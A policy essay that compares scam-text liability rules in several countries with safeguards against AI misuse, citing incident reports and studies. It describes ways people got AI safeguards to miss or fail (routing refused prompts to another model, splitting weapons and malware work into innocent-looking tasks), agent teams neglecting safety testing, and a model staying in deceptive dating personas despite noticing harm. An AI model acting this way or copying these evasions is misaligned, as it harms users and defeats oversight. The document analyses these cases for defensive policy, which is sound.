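If the bulk sender in the example had to pay for everyone else's losses, it would stop 99% of scams out of self-interest. Lawyers call the party that can avoid a cost most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider", and the idea is that the law should make that party liable. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) summarises this principle from Guido Calabresi's earlier work on accidents.

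Often nobody knows which party that is. Calabresi and Melamed would then put the cost on whoever can most easily get the right party to act. A carrier may be a good candidate, because it contracts with aggregators, which contract with bulk senders. A recipient has no contract with any company on the scammer's side of the chain.

Varian warns that making the cheapest preventer pay for every failure works only in special cases, such as total effort. Suppose a scammer can enter through either of two aggregators. If the first must always pay and also compensate the second for its losses, the second has no reason to check its customers, and the scammer will use it however careful the first is. A negligence rule works better here. A court or regulator sets a standard of care, and a company pays only if it falls below that standard.

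Under a negligence rule, someone still has to bear the loss even when every company has met the standard. *Sharing Residual Liability* notes that the law has traditionally put this loss entirely on either the injurer or the victim, and considers when they should share it.

Besides cheap prevention, Calabresi wanted to reduce the burden of bearing losses and the cost of running the system, according to Pardolesi and Tassone in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*. A bank can spread over millions of customers a loss that could take most of a pensioner's savings. In Singapore, scam victims aged 65 and over lost an average of about S$42,000 each in the first half of 2026.

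### Singapore's register of sender names

Singapore set up a register of SMS sender names in March 2022. Since 31 January 2023, any organisation that texts under a name instead of a number has had to register that name. Texts from unregistered names still arrive, but the phone shows the sender as "Likely-SCAM". Smart Nation's *SMS Sender ID Registry (SSIR)* compares this label to a spam folder.

The telecoms regulator, IMDA, reports that SMS scams fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, while registration was still voluntary. It also reports that SMS scam cases fell by 70% in the three months after registration became compulsory. The number of registered organisations grew from 198 in October 2022 to almost 4,000 by December 2023.

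These are large falls, but the register may not deserve all the credit. The first comparison starts before the register existed, in a quarter when fraudsters were impersonating the bank OCBC in a wave of texts. Singapore's carriers also began scanning texts for scams in 2022. They and the register together blocked more than 20 million texts between 2023 and October 2024, according to MAS and IMDA (2024). (MAS is Singapore's central bank.)

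Scams as a whole did not fall at first. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) gives these totals:

| First half of | Scam cases | Losses (S$ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 13,576 | 342.1 |
| 2023 | 22,853 | 309.4 |
| 2024 | 26,563 | 522.4 |
| 2025 | 19,644 | 500.2 |
| 2026 | 16,821 | 410.6 |

Some scammers did change channels. The New Paper's *Don't fall prey* reports that, according to police, criminals had "pivoted to other means" after registration became compulsory. But this can't explain most of the rise in 2023. SMS accounted for only about 8% of scam reports in the second quarter of 2022. If the share was the same throughout the first half of that year, there were roughly 1,100 SMS cases in those six months, whereas total cases rose by more than 9,000 over the following year.

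By the first half of 2026, 89% of scam cases began on an online platform. Police also say parcel scams are continuing on Apple's iMessage, which the SMS register doesn't cover.

Carriers still blocked more than 11 million suspected scam texts in the same six months. The government's registered name, gov.sg, has been used for 360 million texts, none of them scams. A register can evidently protect a name very well without stopping fraudsters from using another channel.

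Singapore has since extended its duties to some of those channels. Codes of practice issued in August 2026 cover iMessage and Google's messaging service as well as social media and online shops. The government has proposed penalties of up to S$10 million for companies that do not comply.

### Who pays for a scam in Singapore

Since December 2024, Singapore has had a rule for sharing some scam losses, the Shared Responsibility Framework. Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement shared responsibility framework for phishing scams* describes the order of payment:

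1. If the bank has breached any of its duties, it bears the whole loss.
2. If the bank has met its duties but the carrier has not, the carrier is liable.
3. If both have met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

A carrier must accept texts with sender names only from authorised aggregators, block those from anyone else, and filter out malicious links. IMDA says the bank comes first because it looks after the customer's money and can stop the money from leaving the account.

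This is a negligence rule that puts the bank before the carrier in the order of payment. It gives both a reason to meet the listed duties, but little reason to do more. A carrier whose filter complies with the rule but misses the parcel text pays nothing. The rule doesn't require bulk senders or messaging apps to pay, and a carrier's duties don't help a victim whose scam came by iMessage.

The rule is also limited to unauthorised transactions that result from phishing, according to IMDA's *Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams* (2023). In the first half of 2026, victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of reported scams, so at most a fifth of cases, about 3,200, could qualify.

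Extending the rule to transfers that victims make themselves would give banks a reason to stop more of those transfers, but banks would also stop more legitimate ones. They must already block transactions or hold them for at least 24 hours when someone rapidly drains a large balance. MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) says this has inconvenienced some legitimate customers, and that many flagged transactions turn out to be genuine.

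Sharing information may help catch more fraud without this drawback. In a trial, police gave selected banks details of accounts linked to scams. For every account on the list, the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported.

### Australia, Britain and the United States

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 spreads duties more widely. The government can designate industries, starting with banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms. Companies in those industries must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams, and face penalties of more than A$50 million for serious failures. A victim can seek compensation from any company that failed in these duties, and several may have to share the cost.

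The Act also reduces the legal risk of blocking something genuine. A company that acts in good faith and proportionately against a suspected scam is protected from being sued for it for up to 28 days while it investigates. That should make carriers and banks more willing to act on incomplete evidence.

Australia has its own register of sender names, with unregistered names labelled "Unverified" from 1 July 2026. Five months is too short to judge its effect, especially since scammers can respond as they did in Singapore.

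Britain puts more of the cost on banks. Since October 2024, the sending and receiving banks have had to split the cost of reimbursing most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. This covers the transfers that Singapore's rule leaves out, and the banks pay even if they did nothing wrong. Carriers don't contribute. From 2027, Ofcom will require carriers to block reported links and numbers, but they won't have to pay for the losses they fail to prevent.

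US carriers rely largely on their own contracts. A business that sends texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers must register its identity and the purpose of each campaign with The Campaign Registry, an industry database. Bulk senders such as Twilio have blocked unregistered texts from these numbers since 2023. The 2022 SMS experiment therefore tested an easier route than fraudsters have today, though they can still give false details or use a SIM farm.

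Americans lost $470 million to text scams in 2024, so registration has not solved the problem. Losses might have been higher without it, but nobody can tell without counts of scams from before and after registration began, separated by route.

### Who must act under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also divides duties among the companies in a chain, but it defines a "deployer" as an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A business that builds a writing assistant on another company's model and sells it, called a deployer so far, is normally the "provider" of an AI system under the Act.

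| Party, in the Act's terms | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform the businesses that build on it |
| Provider of a model with "systemic risk" | Also test the model against attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test the system and design it so that people can oversee it |
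| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor its use |

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

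The duty to inform other businesses fills a gap, because a company can't choose sensible filters without knowing where the model is weak. But the Act doesn't require a company that sells a writing assistant to look for parcel scams, since a writing assistant is not normally a high-risk system. The provider of a very capable model must reduce systemic risks, but these are risks of large-scale harm and may not include ordinary fraud.

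The Act deals more directly with "nudification" apps, which use AI to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the European Commission's announcement, a ban on them began to apply on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Like the Act's other prohibitions, it is aimed at those who supply a banned system or use it professionally. A company that breaks a prohibition can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

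A company that sells an app for digitally undressing strangers in photos knows what its product is for, so the ban puts the duty on a party that can easily prevent the harm. A general image generator is a harder case because most of its uses are harmless. If an image gets through, the social network that spreads it has separate duties under another EU law, the Digital Services Act.

### The suits against OpenAI

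Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

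If the states win, OpenAI will have to act, and there will be little doubt about who was responsible. It trains the model and runs the product, so it can change the training, the filters and the age checks. The suits are therefore unlikely to settle how to divide the blame when one company supplies the model and an independent business builds a chatbot on it.

Liability is also easier to apply to these harms than to fraud. A family can see which chatbot a relative was using and may have a record of the conversation. Someone who receives a parcel scam usually can't tell whether AI wrote it, or which model did, so the company that could have refused the request may never face a claim.

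### When no one in a team is responsible for safety

Shared responsibility can also fail for reasons other than money. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents working towards the same goal. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

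Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the work into eight parts. With three of the five models tested, the teams' software caught 35 to 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's did. With the other two, the gap was 5 points or less.

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. Across all five models, they estimated these improvements over the ordinary team:

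| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Single agent | 24 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 |
| Team with both a specification and a lead | 32 |

One of the coders served as safety lead. It was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any coder's files. Having a lead helped inconsistently on its own, and worked reliably only when combined with a written specification. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.

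Another Claude model read the transcripts to find out why the teams did worse. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete software, notice that it was missing sick patients, or try to fix the problem once they noticed it. When the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the average gap between teams and single agents shrank from 24 points to 4.

On a second task, recommending news articles, the teams again did worse, but these behaviours clearly explained the gap for only one model. The study also covers only Anthropic's models. The safer arrangements caught more sepsis but required more spending on treatment, much as a stricter filter catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones.

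The agents had no profits to protect, yet there were still problems that none of them handled. Separate companies have that difficulty as well as the conflicting incentives that Varian describes. They also have no equivalent of the safety lead, who could change any file. A carrier can refuse a bulk sender's traffic and a model provider can close a deployer's account, but neither can repair the filter of the company it cuts off.

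## Where does the comparison with texts and email fail?

The comparison holds well for mass scams but poorly for help with weapons. A scam text goes to someone who doesn't want it, usually does little harm on its own, resembles thousands of others and draws complaints. A single harmful AI output may do serious damage, and it may go to the person who asked for it, resemble no earlier example and draw no complaints. An AI agent's output can also take effect before anyone else can check it.

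### The recipient may want the harmful output

A phone's owner doesn't want to be robbed, so he has good reason to leave the spam filter on. But when a user asks a model for malware, the user and the provider are in opposition, as Rescorla puts it. If the filter ran on the user's own computer, as a spam filter runs on a phone, he would turn it off.

The deployer may be just as unwilling. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades the immune system. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the investigation that followed led to a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The service's developer had set it up to send another company's model the prompts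 that Claude would refuse, and later added an automatic test that failed if such a prompt still reached Claude. In the phone network, the equivalent would be an aggregator that steered scam texts to whichever carrier had the weakest filter.

The best reply is that someone downstream often does want protection, such as the person who receives the scam or the company whose servers are under attack. That person can filter only if the harm arrives through a channel the attacker doesn't control. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run the characters in more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users to keep messaging. Those users would have welcomed a filter, but the messages never left the studio's apps. Apple and Google could still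 have rejected the apps, so the studio added an interface component that switched on only during app store review.

The comparison also fails when the chatbot itself harms the user. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, filed three suits against OpenAI in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers another suit, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Someone in a crisis may want an answer that they would want to be protected from on another day.

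A ChatGPT feature makes use of that. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* explains that a user can name one adult in advance, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects signs of serious self-harm risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* adds that a small team of trained people reviews the case before the contact gets a message. So for self-harm, a willing person can serve as the last layer, but only if the user nominates one beforehand, which a fraudster would not do.

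### One success may be enough

Spam does harm in proportion to how much of it arrives, and partial filtering can cut the profit by even more than the harm. Suppose a mailing costs $600 to send and brings in $1,000. A new filter that stops half of the emails that used to get through cuts the income to $500, and the mailing now loses money. Kanich and colleagues suspect that real margins are thin enough for this to matter. (Spammers can also respond by sending more, as they did when content filters first appeared.)

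For a few outputs, such as serious help with a biological weapon, a single success might do most of the harm. Suppose the same filter catches 99% of a million scam texts and 99% of ten dangerous requests, and its misses are independent. Suppose also that each scam text does the same small harm, while one dangerous answer does all the harm and a second adds nothing:

| | A million scam texts | Ten dangerous requests |
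|---|---:|---:|
| Expected number that get through | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one gets through | almost 100% | 9.6% |
| Expected harm, compared with no filter | 1% | 9.6% |

The filter removes 99% of the harm from the texts but only about 90% of the expected harm from the requests. It would have to catch 99.99% of the requests to bring the chance of a dangerous answer down to one in a thousand. Repeated attempts by an attacker make that target even harder to meet, as calculated earlier.

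A ban after the fact also achieves less with AI than with texts. When a carrier cuts off a spammer, it prevents the rest of the campaign. Anthropic banned a subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards and runs on the customer's own computers with other models, so the ban stopped further development but did not affect the finished product.

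However, a dangerous project usually takes many requests, and each gives the provider another chance to notice it. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and split the work between sessions so that no single session revealed the whole aim. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. Its investigators eventually found the group by examining its activity as a whole. By then the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation tools that it could use without Claude.

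The evidence from biology is also mixed. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two old, weak ones, and Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical. Claude Opus 5 wrote another user a complete grant application in about an hour, on the genes that help orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifier allowed the request because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Reviewing accounts for patterns works much better against a project that lasts weeks than against one that lasts an hour.

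Anthropic does not assert that any of these researchers intended harm, and the same work could lead to a vaccine. Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm, because it can't reliably tell what the user intends. For this reason, Anthropic argues for the vetting programmes described earlier.

### AI outputs need not repeat

Carriers and mailbox hosts can share lists of links, phone numbers and fingerprints because spammers reuse them, but an AI model can produce something new for every request.

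Platforms look for child sexual abuse material by comparing each image with a database of hashes, short fingerprints of known illegal images. Rescorla points out that common tools of this kind, such as PhotoDNA, don't judge what an image shows. They miss newly generated images, which have no entry in the database, but remain useful for old images that people pass around. Anthropic uses hash matching and classifiers on what users upload, and reported 5,005 items to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for such reports, in the second half of 2025.

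Spammers varied their wording long before they had language models. In 2008, the Storm botnet filled in templates from lists of words and subject lines, so every email was different. Filters could still match the source, because the emails came from a limited set of hijacked computers. Kanich and colleagues found that computers not yet on a widely used blocklist, but later added to it, were listed after a median delay of an hour and a half.

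AI providers can likewise look at accounts instead of wording. The dating personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and no single exchange showed the deception. Even the system prompt read like one for an ordinary role-playing app. But most of the accounts came through a network of resellers that Anthropic could recognise. Large operations also tend to repeat something across their requests. According to Anthropic, in a campaign of more than 151 million exchanges, people connected with the Chinese company Alibaba put the same instruction into each request they used to try to copy Claude's reasoning.

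Reviewing activity across sessions matters most when an attacker splits up the work. When an Iranian user asked Claude directly for malicious software, it refused nine out of ten requests. The safeguards were less consistent when he divided the project into small, innocent-looking web-development tasks.

Providers can also share what they find. Anthropic published the dating network's web domains and a network address, gave Apple and Google the details of the network's store accounts, and told other AI companies how the studio had used their models. A mailbox host or an app store can use such a report much as it would use a blocklist.

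Attackers come back after they are banned, as spammers do. The operator of the service for life scientists regained access within days of the ban. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba had used, the traffic moved to a second pool. These methods also have almost nothing to match when a person opens one new account and makes one unusual request.

### Nobody reports a harmful answer they asked for

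Carriers learn about scam texts their filters missed when customers forward them to 7726, but someone who asked an AI for malware and got it has no reason to tell the provider.

A user may well complain if an AI provider stops him. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans. A provider therefore learns far more from user feedback about its false positives than about its misses. If it adjusted its filters on that evidence alone, it would keep loosening them.

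Providers have to find the misuse their filters miss in other ways. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists its sources as the company's own detection tools and enforcement staff, intelligence partners, and public information. Partners and public information matter most, because a detection tool that learns only from the misuse it has already flagged will keep missing the rest. Anthropic's published cases are the most notable ones it found, so they can't show what share of misuse it catches.

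An AI provider's users may come back and describe what happened, whereas fraudsters don't tell a phone carrier how their texts did. The group in Yemen returned to Claude within hours of the rocket test to work out why the test had failed.

The model's own reasoning could serve as another kind of report. In a small number of the dating conversations, some with users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A provider could search for such passages and send them to a reviewer. This works only if the provider can see the traffic, and the service for life scientists hid its content by using accounts with no data retention.

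### An action may take effect at once

A carrier can hold a text briefly while checking it. If an AI agent deletes a database, no message is in transit, so no later layer can stop the deletion.

Irreversible actions by AI agents seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 random tool calls. About 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Human involvement was less common for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Claude judged each call on its own, because Anthropic can't reliably link a business customer's calls into whole sessions or see any checks that happen later. The data are also from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have since become much more capable.

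The obvious reply is to require approval before an agent acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) tested how well this works for its coding agent. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it had no effect.) It then gave the same commands to an automated classifier. The published counts give this breakdown:

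| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. As a second layer behind the classifier, the testers would have caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or 5%. The share of dangerous commands they blocked also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

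The testers were working in an artificial environment with none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. But real users of Claude Code approve 97% of such requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, which suggests that people pay more attention when an agent asks them about something larger and less often. (A user may also reject a plan because it is clumsy, not because it is dangerous.)

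Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic made the classifier the default for several of its plans in August 2026, and the company benefits commercially if people let agents work longer without interruption.

Approval before action can therefore replace the missing later layer, and it doesn't have to depend on a tired human. But in this product it mainly protects the user from the agent's mistakes and from outsiders who try to hijack the agent. A user who wants to do damage can switch to another mode or run the command himself. The remaining checks on him are the provider's classifiers and the victim's own security, which have little time to act. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals went from a single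 stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, a Russian espionage group had agents monitor whether security products recognised its malware and automatically rebuild it until the products stopped recognising it.

### Which harms resemble spam?

| Harm | Who would want to stop it | What one success does | How far the comparison holds |
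|---|---|---|---|
| Mass scams | The recipient | Usually little | Far |
| Sexual deepfakes | The person shown, but often not the viewer | Harm that grows as copies spread | For sharing, not for creation |
| Cyberattack | The target | Anything from nothing to a major breach | In part |
| Self-harm advice | The user at other times, and the family | Possibly a death | Very little |
| Weapons | The public | Possibly many deaths | Hardly at all |

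The comparison fits scams best because the AI output becomes an ordinary message sent to an unwilling recipient. It fits less well when the fraud targets one person. Rescorla cites a mother who paid $15,000 after hearing an imitation of her daughter's voice, and a Swiss businessman who transferred several million francs to someone imitating his partner. A carrier has no mass mailing to notice in these cases because one convincing call is enough.

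Sexual deepfakes resemble spam once they start to circulate. The person shown can report an image, and a platform can then block copies with a hash. When the image is first generated, however, the user wants it, and the first copy may already do harm. The provider can't check for consent, so it can refuse either all explicit images or at least those of well-known people. When X built the Grok image generator into its social network without effective limits, users turned ordinary photos from the site into explicit images on a large scale. The same company controlled both creation and sharing. Closing a single site may achieve less. After Mr. Deepfakes shut down, some research found that activity moved elsewhere without falling overall.

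**Cyberattacks** come in both kinds. One criminal in Anthropic's report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Like spam, this attack has a huge number of targets and a low success rate, and a company that removes passwords and keys from its apps is safe from it. But a related group broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The target of a cyberattack does want to stop it and, like a mailbox host, has its own layers of defense. It can also use AI to find its weaknesses before attackers do. Rescorla reports that Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox with an Anthropic model, though he thinks attackers have the advantage for now.

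**Self-harm advice** has no distribution channel. The conversation is between the user and the product, so only the companies that run the model and the product can step in, unless the user has arranged for someone else to be told. There is also usually no repeated message for a filter to match. As with spam, there is a victim who may complain, or whose family may, but a lawsuit after a death is a far slower signal than a spam report.

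**Weapons** differ most from spam. There are few attempts, most of the suspicious work has an innocent explanation, and a filter can hardly learn from its misses. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A filter on the model can also achieve more when knowledge is the main obstacle. In an experiment that Rescorla cites, two physicists designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published sources, but building it would still have required nuclear material. For chemical and biological weapons, many of the ingredients are easier to get and the laboratory technique is harder, so a model's advice could make more difference.
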